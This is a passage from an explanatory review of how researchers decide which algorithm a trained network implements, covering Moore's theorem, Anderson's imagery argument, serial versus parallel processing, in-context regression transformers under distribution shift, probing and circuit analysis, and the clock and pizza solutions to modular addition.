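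Other ties between parameters can't be broken by testing more contexts. The Bayesian predictor for regression has a noise variance σ² and a prior variance τ², but its point predictions depend only on their ratio. It makes the same point predictions with σ² = 1 and τ² = 2 as with σ² = 2 and τ² = 4, whatever the context. Separating the two cases requires an output other than point predictions. If the network outputs a whole distribution for the label, the variance of that distribution is twice as large in the second case.

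### Moore's theorem on black boxes

In 1956 the computer scientist Edward Moore studied how much an experimenter can learn about a machine from its inputs and outputs alone. His machines have a finite number of internal states, and each input symbol moves the machine from one state to another. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite set of tests, other machines would have given the same results, even though a further test could distinguish them from the first. For example, another machine can count the input symbols, behave like the original until the count reaches the length of the longest test, and behave differently afterwards.

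The theorem assumes no limit on the rival machine's number of states. If the experimenter knows that both machines have at most n states and can restart them, any difference must appear on some input sequence of at most 2n − 1 symbols. For two machines with three states each and two possible input symbols, trying all 32 sequences of five symbols is enough to reveal any difference.

A transformer with a limited context and finite numerical precision has only finitely many inputs, so in principle a researcher could test them all. But a list of 40 three-digit numbers can take 10¹²⁰ forms, which is too many to test in practice. Sohail and Ali note that infinitely many algorithms agree with any given one on a finite set of inputs. To draw a conclusion about untested inputs, a researcher needs an assumption that restricts the possible algorithms, as Moore's limit on the number of states does. For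 instance, if the prediction is known to be linear in the query, 20 suitable queries in a 20-weight problem determine the network's predictions for all other queries with the same context. Conclusions about other contexts require a further assumption.

### Anderson's argument about mental images

Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about whether people store mental images as picture-like arrays or as abstract statements, called propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not decide between them. A theory of representation predicts behaviour only when combined with a theory of the processes that use the representation, and theories with different representations can make the same predictions if their processes are chosen suitably.

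The proof is short. Suppose that one theory encodes a stimulus as an internal state, transforms that state with an operation T, and converts the result into a response. Let f translate each of its states into a state of a rival theory, and let f⁻¹ translate back. The rival can then use the operation

T* = translate back with f⁻¹, apply T, translate forward with f

and apply f⁻¹ again before responding. It goes through a matching state at every step and gives the same responses. It also gives the same reaction times, provided that it can do the extra translation fast enough.

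Anderson's main example is an experiment in which people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or a mirror image. One theory holds that people rotate a grid of dots in small steps until the letter is upright. In the propositional version, a list describes the letter's lines and angles, and each step changes the angles slightly. This operation is simpler than the proof suggests because it can change the angles directly, without translating anything into a grid. Pylyshyn (1979) argued that a propositional model could easily reproduce the reaction times that others had taken as proof of picture-like rotation.

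Two forms of gradient descent for regression also can't be told apart from a network's outputs. The usual form stores a weight vector, while the attention layers that von Oswald and colleagues designed update the labels instead.

As Anderson states, the argument holds only if the rival representation preserves every distinction that the original makes. A network that kept only Σxy could not imitate ridge regression, because it could not distinguish a context with Σx² = 5 and Σxy = 8 from one with Σx² = 20 and Σxy = 8. With λ = 0.5, ridge regression gives these contexts weights of 1.45 and 0.39, respectively.

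Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. The fallacies Hayes-Roth lists include the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of the rival theories. The paper also argues that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. The proof is still valid, since it covers only theories that meet its condition, but the criticism limits how many real disputes it applies to.

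Anderson's assumption about speed is also less safe for a network than for a mind whose hardware nobody understands. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of storage, and translating between representations uses up both, so some imitations that are possible in principle will not fit. For example, the matrix-storing construction does not fit in the small networks that Akyürek and colleagues trained.

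Anderson thought theories of the mind could still be tested, because evidence against one model also counts against all its equivalents, and most models are not equivalent to the true one. He preferred building a complete model that fits the data to arguing about whether the mind uses pictures or propositions, and suggested parsimony, efficiency and physiology as further grounds for choosing between models.

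### Serial and parallel processing

The dispute over serial and parallel processing shows how researchers can sometimes distinguish between algorithms that fit the same data equally well. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, people saw a list of one to six digits and then judged whether a test digit had been on it. Their reaction times rose linearly with the length of the list, and many psychologists concluded that people check the digits one at a time.

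Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why this does not follow. Suppose checking one digit takes 40 milliseconds on average. A serial process then takes an average of 40, 80, 120 and 160 milliseconds for one to four digits. A parallel process that checks all the digits at once, with no loss of speed and with exponentially distributed checking times, takes 40, 60, 73 and 83. That curve flattens, so a straight line rules out this parallel process.

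But a parallel process may have limited capacity. Suppose it divides a fixed capacity equally among the unfinished digits and redivides it whenever it finishes one. It then finishes a digit every 40 milliseconds on average, just like the serial process. If the times are exponentially distributed, the two processes also have the same distribution of total times. We can therefore infer from the straight line that capacity is limited, but not that the process is serial.

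Townsend's answer was to design better experiments, and the paper describes six methods. In one, every item on display is a target, and people can respond as soon as they find the first. A standard serial process takes the same time however many targets there are, while all parallel processes with unlimited capacity, and many with limited capacity, get faster as targets are added. Such studies have mostly supported parallel processing. A constant time would be less conclusive, because the parallel process with a fixed total capacity would also take 40 milliseconds to finish its first item.

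Another method slows two subprocesses separately and then together. If each takes 100 milliseconds and slowing it adds 50, a serial process takes 200 milliseconds normally, 250 with one subprocess slowed and 300 with both slowed. A parallel process that has to finish both takes 100, 150 and 150, because the two delays overlap.

Other tests use accuracy. If an experimenter interrupts a serial process, at most one item should be half finished. A parallel process can leave several half finished, and people should then confuse several items with similar-looking ones on the same trial. This test could separate the serial process from the fixed-capacity parallel one, but it could not rule out a hybrid that switches rapidly between items, so Townsend recommends combining several methods.

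Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still describe serial and parallel models as "shockingly hard to tell apart". They add that researchers must consider capacity, when the process stops, and whether the items affect each other, because earlier work often confused these properties with the order of processing.

### Timing, errors and simplicity as evidence about networks

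A textbook chapter, *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, lists four kinds of evidence that psychologists use beyond matching outputs: how difficulty changes from problem to problem, what errors people make, what intermediate states they pass through, and whether their beliefs can alter the process. Pylyshyn favours the first, which is mostly unavailable for a transformer that answers in a single pass. A language model that reasons in writing provides something similar, since the researcher can count the tokens it writes for each problem.

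Errors are a more promising way to tell two algorithms apart, because procedures that give the same answer when run perfectly can go wrong differently when they have too few steps or too little precision. For example, gradient descent and direct inversion both eventually give the OLS weights, but gradient descent that stops too soon makes its largest errors in directions with small eigenvalues. This is why the ill-conditioned inputs that Fu and colleagues used were informative.

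The test of whether beliefs alter the process can also be adapted to language models. If a model had a fixed, built-in rule for updating on coin flips, the weight it gives to old flips should not depend on how the researcher words the question. Li and colleagues found that the weight did change with the wording, which counts against a single built-in rule even if some rule that discounts old flips fits the answers to each wording.

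Simplicity is a weaker guide. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* warns against preferring the more efficient algorithm, because brains may not be efficient. It cites Sternberg's finding that reaction times did not depend on where the target digit was in the list, which suggests that people keep scanning after they find it. But this inference assumes a serial search, and a parallel search that treated all positions equally would also show no effect of position, even if it stopped as soon as it found the digit. The warning still seems right for networks, since training for accuracy does not directly reward an elegant procedure.

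### What more contexts can settle

More contexts can distinguish two candidates only if the contexts vary in the property on which the candidates differ. This property is the eigenvalues for ridge regression and early stopping, the number of examples for input noise, and the length and order of the flips for prior strength and discounting. If both candidates have fixed parameters, one well-chosen context can be enough.

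Unless the researcher can bound the set of possible algorithms, some untested alternative always remains, so Moore's limit never disappears entirely. Each new kind of context rules out more alternatives, and those that remain must behave in increasingly peculiar ways, such as switching rules only on untested inputs.

Testing more contexts cannot separate procedures that compute the same function, or parameters that affect the outputs only through their ratio. An accurate description of such a result covers all the possibilities, for instance "ridge regression or any procedure with the same outputs". Townsend objected to calling a process serial by convention when the data did not show whether it was, because other researchers soon treat the convention as fact. Calling a network's algorithm "ridge regression" carries the same risk when the network might equally be averaging the steps of gradient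 descent.

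## Does a good fit survive new kinds of input?

An estimator gives an answer for every context, including kinds absent from the network's training data. With noiseless labels and at least as many independent examples as weights, OLS recovers the weights exactly, whatever the inputs' size or direction. A network that runs OLS should therefore keep matching it under distribution shift, when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. If it stops matching, the network and OLS are different functions, even if earlier tests found no difference between them.

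### Training on half of the input space

Hill and colleagues tested this with 12-layer transformers on noiseless problems with 20 weights and 40 examples. They chose a random 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional input space and projected every training input onto it, so the inputs had no component in the other ten directions. The weights still varied in all 20 dimensions. They tested the transformer on new problems with inputs from the training subspace, from the 10-dimensional subspace at right angles to it, or from the full space.

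The transformer did well in the training subspace, but its errors were much larger in the orthogonal subspace and the full space. OLS works equally well in all three once it has enough examples (10 in either subspace, 20 in the full space). Hill and colleagues also multiplied the part of each input inside the training subspace by t and the part outside it by 1 − t. The transformer's error grew gradually as t fell from 1 to 0.

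Hill and colleagues tested whether the transformer was running "projected" OLS, which uses only the part of each input inside the training subspace. On the blended inputs, projected OLS made different errors from the transformer, so it doesn't explain the failure either. For example, suppose there are two weights, 1 and 2, and the second entry of every training input was zero. A test context with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) has labels 3 and 1, from which OLS recovers both weights. Projected OLS would drop the second entry, treat both inputs as 1 and estimate the first weight as 2, the average of the labels.

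Restricting the weights, rather than the inputs, to a subspace gave nearly the same results. Another test multiplied all the inputs by a factor between 0.5 and 10. The errors of OLS and ridge regression hardly changed, while those of a transformer trained at a single scale rose rapidly. Training on inputs at one, two and three times the usual size substantially reduced this rise.

### Two directions that mark familiar prompts

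Hill and colleagues also looked inside the network for a sign that an input was unfamiliar. For each prompt, they collected the activations just before the final readout and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of their size. Two directions dominated on prompts from the training subspace and were almost the same in every prompt, whereas the leading directions varied between prompts from the orthogonal subspace.

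One test measured how closely each prompt's two leading directions matched a reference pair, and marked out the region that should contain 95% of familiar prompts. That region contained 94% of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19% of those from the orthogonal subspace. For a transformer trained on the full input space, the figures were 91% and 93%, so the difference came from the training data rather than the subspaces themselves.

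Error tended to be lower when alignment with the reference pair was closer (r = −0.56). But this correlation pools familiar and unfamiliar prompts, which differ in both alignment and error, so it doesn't show that alignment predicts error among prompts of the same kind. In a preliminary test, the language model Qwen3-4B decoded a common letter-substitution cipher with 43% accuracy and a rarer one with 10%, and its activations differed between the two ciphers in a similar way.

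These two directions indicate when a prompt is unfamiliar, but they don't identify the algorithm. Removing all the other directions changed the restricted transformer's predictions by a mean squared difference of 0.195, only about 2% of the variance of its training labels. That is still large compared with the errors of an accurate network on long contexts, so the other directions must account for much of the fine detail in the predictions.

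### How close does a match have to be?

Hill and colleagues found that, even without a distribution shift, the error of OLS was several orders of magnitude below the transformer's once the context had enough examples to determine the weights. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found the same problem in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, where their transformers' mean squared error levelled off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. They traced part of the difficulty to multiplication, since transformers struggled to learn even to multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry with high precision.

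Yet earlier studies had reported close agreement with OLS, and Fu and colleagues described their transformer as converging to the OLS solution. The measurements are compatible because a mean squared error of 10⁻⁵ means a typical error of about 0.003, which is less than 0.1% of a typical label (about 4.5) in the set-up with 20 weights. The two curves would overlap on a graph with a linear axis but be nine powers of ten apart on a logarithmic one.

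This error is therefore consistent with the claim that the network agrees with OLS to within 1%, but not with the claim that it computes OLS to machine precision. The error is also weak evidence about the network's steps, because a person who rounds every intermediate result to three digits can still be doing long division. Ordinary training only weakly penalizes this error. In the problems that Garg and colleagues used, nearly all of the unavoidable training error comes from contexts with fewer than 20 examples, and removing a remaining error of 10⁻⁵ would lower the average training error by less than 0.01%.

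Liu and colleagues reduced the gap by training models to carry out a single gradient descent update and then applying them repeatedly. These models' error was two orders of magnitude lower than that of transformers of the same size trained in the usual way.

### Inputs altered to force a wrong answer

Someone can also change a network's inputs to cause an error. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered a few examples in a context to make a network give a specific wrong prediction. If two predictors compute the same function, an alteration that works on one must also work on the other.

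For the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), one gradient step from zero with α = 0.05 gives a weight of 0.8 and a prediction of 2.4 at a query of 3. An attacker who wants a prediction of 6 can change the second label from 3 to 9, which raises the weight to 0.1 × (2 + 18) = 2 and the prediction to 6. The same change makes OLS predict 12, which is also wrong but isn't the answer the attacker wanted.

Anwar and colleagues proved that changing one example can make a trained linear attention layer predict any chosen number, and derived formulas for the change. The formulas worked on linear layers that the team trained. On standard transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, the same changes caused large errors but not the intended prediction. This is evidence against those transformers performing a single gradient step, which their accuracy had already made unlikely.

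The comparison with OLS is more informative. The predictions of OLS and the transformers moved further apart as the target became less plausible. When Anwar and colleagues altered inputs, the gap was much larger if they designed the attack against a transformer than if they designed it against OLS. A transformer that approximates OLS but has extra weaknesses of its own would produce this asymmetry, because an attack on it searches for inputs where the approximation is worst. When they altered labels, the asymmetry appeared only for transformers with 12 and 16 layers.

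Anwar and colleagues also compared transformers that differed only in the random seed used for training. Alterations carried over well between small transformers, with three or six layers, but less and less well as the transformers got larger. The researchers suggest that larger transformers may learn different algorithms from one training run to the next. Hagiwara saw a possible case of this in the two-layer networks trained on simple regression, where the network from one run may not have used layer normalisation for the division.

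If an attack often fails to transfer between two transformers trained identically except for the random seed, its failure to transfer to OLS is weaker evidence that the transformer uses a fundamentally different method. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the differences might come from different parameters for the same underlying algorithm.

### What a failure rules out

A large error after a shift rules out exact OLS on the full range of inputs, but it doesn't show that the network has no algorithm. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes Hill and colleagues' findings as consistent with memorisation rather than running an algorithm. But the test problems used new weight vectors, and the transformer solved them when the inputs came from the training subspace, so it must have inferred something about the weights from the context.

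One alternative is a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the weights seen in training. If those weights always came from a 10-dimensional subspace, this predictor is optimal in training but fails on weights outside the subspace, as a well-trained network should. Another is an algorithm that the network runs imperfectly, or only within a limited range of inputs. The table shows which tests can separate these explanations.

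| Test | OLS | Bayesian predictor with the training prior | Trained transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights outside the training subspace | Accurate | Fails | Failed |
| No label noise, after training with noise | Accurate | Acts like ridge regression | Acted like ridge regression |
| Inputs ten times larger | Accurate | Accurate | Failed |
| Weights outside a wide range of training directions | Accurate | Fails | Accurate |

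Hill and colleagues' results on restricted weights and on label noise favour the Bayesian predictor over OLS. So does their result on the kinds of problem seen in training. When they trained transformers on problems whose weights came from subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, the error levelled off after about 5, 10 and 15 examples respectively. OLS needs 20 examples because it doesn't use the restriction on the weights.

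The failure on larger inputs doesn't fit this explanation. Multiplying the inputs by ten doesn't change the weights, which stay well within the prior, so the Bayesian predictor would still recover them. An algorithm that works only within a limited range of input sizes explains the failure better, and would also explain why training on several input sizes reduced the problem.

The experiment with restricted inputs is less conclusive. The training inputs never reached ten of the weights, so the labels contained no information about them, and a prior that let those weights vary would give the same predictions throughout training as one that fixed them at zero. Hill and colleagues' Bayesian baseline used a prior that varied equally in all directions, so it passes the test. A predictor whose prior fixed the ten weights at zero would fail, but as its assumed noise shrinks to zero, it becomes the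 projected OLS that didn't match the transformer. A version that assumed more noise would shrink its weights and might fit better.

### How the variety of training weights changes the result

A network can also fail after a shift because it is faithfully running a known algorithm. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, studied a single linear attention layer trained on weights from one r-dimensional subspace. The best such layer takes one step of gradient descent and, with long contexts, projects the result onto that subspace. If the test weights come from a subspace tilted by an angle θ, the projection removes part of them and leaves an error of

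r sin²θ

plus any label noise. With r = 5 and no noise, the error is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, where the layer does no better than always predicting zero. A six-layer GPT-2 network had the same errors when given enough examples. (*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) derives a corresponding formula for one layer of softmax attention, whose error also depends on the geometry of the shift.)

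Kwon and colleagues then drew each training weight vector from one of two orthogonal subspaces. Both kinds of network now did well on weights between the two subspaces, which training had essentially never included. A Bayesian predictor certain that the weights lay in one subspace or the other would have an error of about 2.5 halfway between them.

The training weights also varied very slightly in every direction, with a variance of 0.00001. With noiseless labels, an exact Bayesian predictor could use this variation to recover any weights. But it would then also have succeeded after training on a single subspace, where the GPT-2 network failed. Least squares restricted to the directions that were common in training explains both results, while the prior doesn't, with or without the small variance.

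In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against the Bayesian predictor. They used ten-dimensional weight vectors of length one and drew the training vectors from a spherical cap, which contains every direction within a certain angle of its centre. Transformers trained on caps narrower than the 120° mentioned earlier failed outside them, while those trained on wider caps were about equally accurate in every direction.

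Suppose the cap extends to 135° from its centre and the test vector points 175° from that centre. The nearest vector the prior allows is 40° away, which leaves the Bayesian predictor with a squared error of about 0.47 however many examples it sees. The transformers did far better. They generalised here because they did not match the Bayesian predictor, which is optimal for their training data.

By contrast, transformers trained on narrow caps beat OLS on short contexts inside those caps, which is possible only if they use information about the likely weights. The same architecture can therefore learn a specialised predictor or a general one, depending on the variety of its training problems, and a fit on familiar problems may not show which it learned. Label noise moved the transition from about 120° to about 135°.

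### Predicting a failure in advance

An explanation faces a stronger test if it has to predict how badly the network will fail. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures the failure but does not predict it. It trains transformers to decide between two hypotheses, for which the best method uses the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than the other. When the researchers tripled the size of an irrelevant shift in the data, accuracy fell from about 78% to 64%, and the correlation between the network's outputs and the logarithm of the exact ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57. They conclude that the network approximates the rule locally. The correlation was already well below 1 on familiar data, so the larger shift widened an existing gap.

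In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) calculated in advance how large an error a change of input would cause. They trained transformers on sequences of 64 symbols, each always standing for the same pair of values. The two values followed separate Markov chains. For the test, they shuffled which symbol stood for which pair. A general Markov predictor could eventually learn the new transitions, but a Bayesian predictor with the training prior would keep treating each symbol as its old pair, so no amount of data would remove its error.

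In one version of the test, they calculated that this predictor's loss would end up 2.237 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew the true transitions. After 1,024 symbols, the measured gap was 2.299 bits for this predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. In a version with less predictable chains, the gaps were 1.039 and 1.040. They also replaced one or both chains partway through a sequence. The Bayesian prediction was that replacing both would add 0.345 bits of loss, twice as much as replacing one, and the transformer's extra loss was 0.350.

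These predictions are much better evidence than a close fit on familiar sequences, because they had no parameters fitted to the transformer and they concern inputs on which it does badly. They support the Bayesian explanation for this family of problems, but not for regression, where the results on larger inputs and wide caps count against it.

The agreement was weaker early in a sequence. After 32 shuffled symbols, the two-layer transformer's loss differed from the Bayesian predictor's by 0.209 bits, and adding two layers reduced the difference to 0.062 bits. Equal losses are also weaker evidence that two predictors match after a shift in the input. The Bayesian predictor is no longer optimal on shuffled sequences, so another predictor can have the same average loss while giving different probabilities to each symbol. Comparing those probabilities symbol by symbol would show whether the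 two predictors agree.

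## What does evidence from inside the network add?

Researchers cannot use outputs to distinguish procedures that compute the same function, but they can look inside the network for the intermediate quantities that differ between those procedures. They can train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity, such as the OLS weights, from the network's activations. They can also use ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its output with an average, and measuring how much the predictions change. In a related method called patching, they copy activations recorded on one input into the network while it processes another.

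Probes give weaker evidence than ablation or patching because they show only that a quantity can be worked out from the activations. Ablation and patching change the network, so they can show what its predictions depend on.

### Probes of regression transformers

Akyürek and colleagues probed a transformer trained on regression problems with four weights, looking for the OLS weights and the moment vector, Xᵀy. They froze the transformer and trained separate probes for each layer and each number of examples. The probes could recover the moment vector from around layer 7 and the OLS weights from around layer 12. They could not recover either accurately from the input layer, so the transformer's computation must have made both easier to read.

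As a control, the researchers trained another transformer on problems that all had the same weights, which left it nothing to learn from the context. Probes were clearly worse at recovering the moment vector from this network, so the vector is not just a by-product of processing lists of numbers.

The order in which the moment vector Xᵀy and the final weights appear in the network does not reveal the algorithm, because both the closed-form solution and gradient descent need Xᵀy first. The closed-form solution multiplies Xᵀy by an inverse at the end, and the first step of gradient descent from zero is proportional to Xᵀy. A probe for something that only one method calculates, such as the inverse of XᵀX, would be more informative.

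Probes with two layers did better than linear ones, so the transformer stores these quantities in a less directly readable form than the constructions in the same study do. Needing two-layer probes also weakens the evidence, because a more powerful probe can do more of the calculation itself. For example, the attention layers that von Oswald and colleagues designed never store a weight vector. In the earlier case with a query of 3, the query's position holds a label of −3.6 after two layers. A probe that could divide would recover the weight after two steps of gradient descent, 3.6/3 = 1.2, even though the network never calculates that number separately.

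A network may store a quantity that its later layers do not use. The layer-by-layer readouts that Fu and colleagues compared with Newton's method are also probes, so they have the same limitation. A stronger test would be to change the stored weight vector and check whether the predictions change to match.

### Circuits behind the behavioural phases

Gibson and colleagues ran the most complete test of whether a behavioural fit corresponds to anything inside a network. Like Park and colleagues, they trained two-layer transformers on ten-state Markov chains. They then compared the outputs with Bayesian versions of the four strategies described earlier: unigram and bigram inference, and unigram and bigram retrieval. In this comparison, they gave equal weight to sequences from training chains and sequences from new chains.

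They then measured how much the first attention layer attended to the previous state, and how much the second attended to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which is what an induction head does. They also estimated how many positions each layer attended to.

Finally, they traced the circuits by ablation. They treated the transformer as a graph, replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. The table summarises the results.

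| Best-fitting predictor | Attention | Traced circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | The first layer spreads over the whole sequence | Turns the state frequencies directly into a prediction |
| Unigram retrieval | The first layer spreads over the whole sequence | Combines the frequencies with the current state to retrieve a stored chain |
| Bigram inference | The first layer focuses on the previous state, the second on states that followed the current one before | Averages what came next, as an induction head does |
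| Bigram retrieval | The first layer focuses on the previous state, the second spreads over the whole sequence | Averages a code for each pair of neighbouring states, then decodes the average into a prediction |

The attention scores changed at the same training times and numbers of chains as the best-fitting predictor did. This is good evidence that the behavioural phases are real, because the attention scores are calculated without the outputs. The circuits are less complete, since transformers restricted to them kept much of their performance only after Gibson and colleagues altered the circuits slightly.

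The outputs of unigram inference and unigram retrieval can look alike because both are nearly uniform. Attention scores would not have separated the two predictors, since the first layer spreads its attention in both cases. Their circuits differ in that unigram retrieval needs the current state to look up the right row of a stored chain, while unigram inference makes almost no use of it. Ablating the signal from the current state should therefore separate them.

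The evidence for bigram retrieval goes further. The network's second attention layer produces a single vector, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector. When they took this vector from a sequence generated by one chain and patched it into the network as it read a sequence from another, the network predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities. Linear probes suggested that the task vector represents how probable each training chain is, not the transition counts. The chain probabilities are also the weights in the retrieval predictor's formula, so the vector appears to carry a term of the fitted formula, and the patching showed that the network's predictions depend on this vector.

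Knowing the circuits also allowed them to predict how changes to training would affect the network. Networks trained on more than about 94 chains moved from unigram to bigram inference, while those trained on fewer began to memorise. The researchers proposed that two circuits compete and that the one that forms sooner suppresses the other. If so, slowing only the growth of the induction head should cause networks to memorise even when trained on more chains, and doing this roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving part of the network a label for the current chain, raised the threshold about tenfold. A behavioural fit could have located the original threshold, but it would not have identified which component to slow down.

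### Two mechanisms behind one predictor

The circuit for bigram retrieval can also generalise to new chains. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that encodes pairs of neighbouring states, averages the codes and decodes the result, but cannot form an induction head. When they trained it on enough different chains, its loss approached that of bigram inference, the best possible predictor for new chains. A full transformer could do the same when they forced the attention in its second layer to spread evenly over the sequence.

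A network whose outputs match bigram inference could therefore contain either mechanism. The averaging mechanism has stricter requirements because it needs a task vector with about as many dimensions as there are transition probabilities, which is 100 for ten states and, by the same rule, 400 for twenty. The ordinary transformers had 64 dimensions, and their attention scores and traced circuit both indicated an induction head.

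### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also learn different mechanisms for the same task without being forced to. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock (on a 12-hour dial, 10 + 3 = 1), using numbers from 0 to 58. Many of the networks represented these numbers as points on circles.

Earlier researchers had found that such networks add the two angles, a method known as the clock algorithm. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues found that other networks average the two points instead, and named this the pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle and divides it into slices. The point halfway between 10 and 3 is at an angle of 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°.

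The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. When the numbers are almost opposite, the midpoint is very close to the centre, so small errors matter more. Networks reduce this problem by combining several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

Both kinds of network give the right answers, but their scores for the possible answers differ. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, a single circle gives a candidate answer c the score

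clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza network less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. A researcher would miss this by recording only the network's answers, but could fit both formulas to its scores. After reducing one network to a single circle, Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. Some of what looks like evidence from inside the network can therefore be obtained by recording its outputs more fully.

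Other evidence required access to the network. In the pizza network, a small change to either input's representation had almost the same effect on a score, while in the clock network the effects differed. When only one circle was left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers certain distances apart, as the formula predicts. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

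The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. The clock algorithm multiplies its inputs, which attention can do, so it dominated when the researchers gave the network's learned attention a large role. In wider networks, attention needed a larger role before the clock dominated, perhaps because the other layers were more capable. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

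The two algorithms together describe only a minority of the trained networks. About 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. In a network, each group of neurons responds to roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth one, and combining several groups leaves one answer. The paper finds this pattern in both kinds of network.

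This need not contradict the earlier findings, since the two kinds of network share a more general plan but still compute their scores differently. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends on the level of description, as Sun and Toneva argue for networks in general.

### Do separate training runs find the same solver?

The clock and the pizza mostly appeared in different architectures. Hagiwara studies the small transformers that learn to fit a line by least squares, and provides evidence that solvers may differ even within one architecture. In the hand-designed version, layer normalisation divides by V, the variance of the inputs. If a trained network does this too, the reciprocal of the standard deviation inside its normalisation step should rise and fall with 1/V across contexts.

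Hagiwara trained ten networks with different data and starting parameters. The correlation between the two quantities was above 0.9 in only two of them. The most accurate network had a correlation of 0.51, and another with nearly the same accuracy had a correlation of 0.10. Ten runs of the follow-up design again produced two correlations above 0.9, with the others between 0.22 and 0.82.

These figures suggest that the networks use more than one solver, but the correlation covers only one normalisation step, at the query's position in the second layer, and a network might divide somewhere else. Ablating the normalisation in all ten networks would give a clearer answer.

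In the network that Hagiwara analysed in the follow-up, the mean squared difference from the network's predictions was 0.000058 for least squares and 0.000061 for four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size. These values are too close to tell the two algorithms apart, but the internal evidence, a correlation of 0.97, favours the closed-form solution. Hagiwara also notes that two layers may be too few for four gradient steps.

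### Sorting networks by what they learn next

Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, propose another kind of evidence, how quickly a network learns something new. They trained 100 small networks, each with different random starting weights, to compute 2x + 2. A network could double x and then add 2, or add 1 to x and then double the result. Both procedures give the same output for every x, so no behavioural fit could distinguish them.

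The researchers expected a network to learn a new function faster if the function required fewer changes to the network's old procedure. For example, a network can compute 2x + 2 by doubling x and then adding 2, or by adding 1 and then doubling. Changing the multiplier to 4 makes the first procedure compute 4x + 2 and the second compute 4x + 4. For either procedure, computing the other function requires changing both numbers. The researchers trained each network further on six pairs of functions like these, and assigned it a procedure if at least five pairs indicated that procedure.

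By this test, 13 networks doubled first, 54 added first, and 33 got no label. If each pair were a coin flip, about 22% of the networks would get a label, and the probability of labelling 67 or more would be less than 10⁻¹³.

That calculation treats the six pairs as independent, but they differ only in the slope of the new line. A network that learns 4x + 4 faster than 4x + 2 will probably also learn 8x + 8 faster than 8x + 2, whatever the reason. The result is strong evidence that the networks differ in some consistent way, but much weaker evidence that they differ in the order of adding and doubling.

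Standard measurements did not reveal the difference:

- The networks' errors, both within the training range and far outside it, did not predict their labels.
- Linear probes recovered both x + 1 and 2x perfectly from every hidden layer. This was almost inevitable, since x + 1 is half the output and 2x is the output minus 2.
- Activations were no more similar within the two groups than between them.
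- Weights were slightly more similar within the groups, but too slightly to predict a network's label reliably.

Morrison and colleagues found much the same in two experiments with image classifiers. They sorted the networks by whether each seemed to detect two shapes jointly or separately, and labelled 53 of 60 networks in one experiment and 56 of 60 in the other.

### Does learning speed reveal an algorithm or define one?

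These experiments don't confirm that the labels are correct if an algorithm consists of steps that correspond to parts of the network. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge this and add a case in which the two kinds of evidence conflict. They hand-built a tiny network that multiplies x by 2 and adds 2. With ordinary gradient descent, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, as expected. When they used a learning rule that also kept the network's weights close to each other, it learned 4x + 4 faster, so the label changed although the network was the same.

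One response is to accept that an algorithm depends partly on the learning rule, so that learning speed helps define the algorithm instead of being evidence about it. Morrison and colleagues take this view seriously, partly because researchers so often fail to find parts of a network that match an algorithm's steps. But it has odd consequences. Choosing a different learning rule for a copy of a network would change the copy's algorithm before any further training, and a network that could no longer learn would have no algorithm.

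Counting changes is also not straightforward. A network normally multiplies x by some weight before adding anything. Doubling that weight turns 2(x + 1) into 2(2x + 1), which is 4x + 2. A network that adds first could therefore reach either of the new functions with one change. Which one it learned faster would depend on how easily training could change each weight.

It seems better to treat learning speed as a measurement of how a network will respond to further training, which is useful in itself and can't be obtained from outputs alone. To use it as evidence of an algorithm, researchers would need something like a model recovery test, in which they build many networks to follow each procedure and check how often the method labels them correctly. The hand-built network is a very small test of this kind, and the method labeled it as expected with only one of the two learning rules.

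### Many explanations for one network

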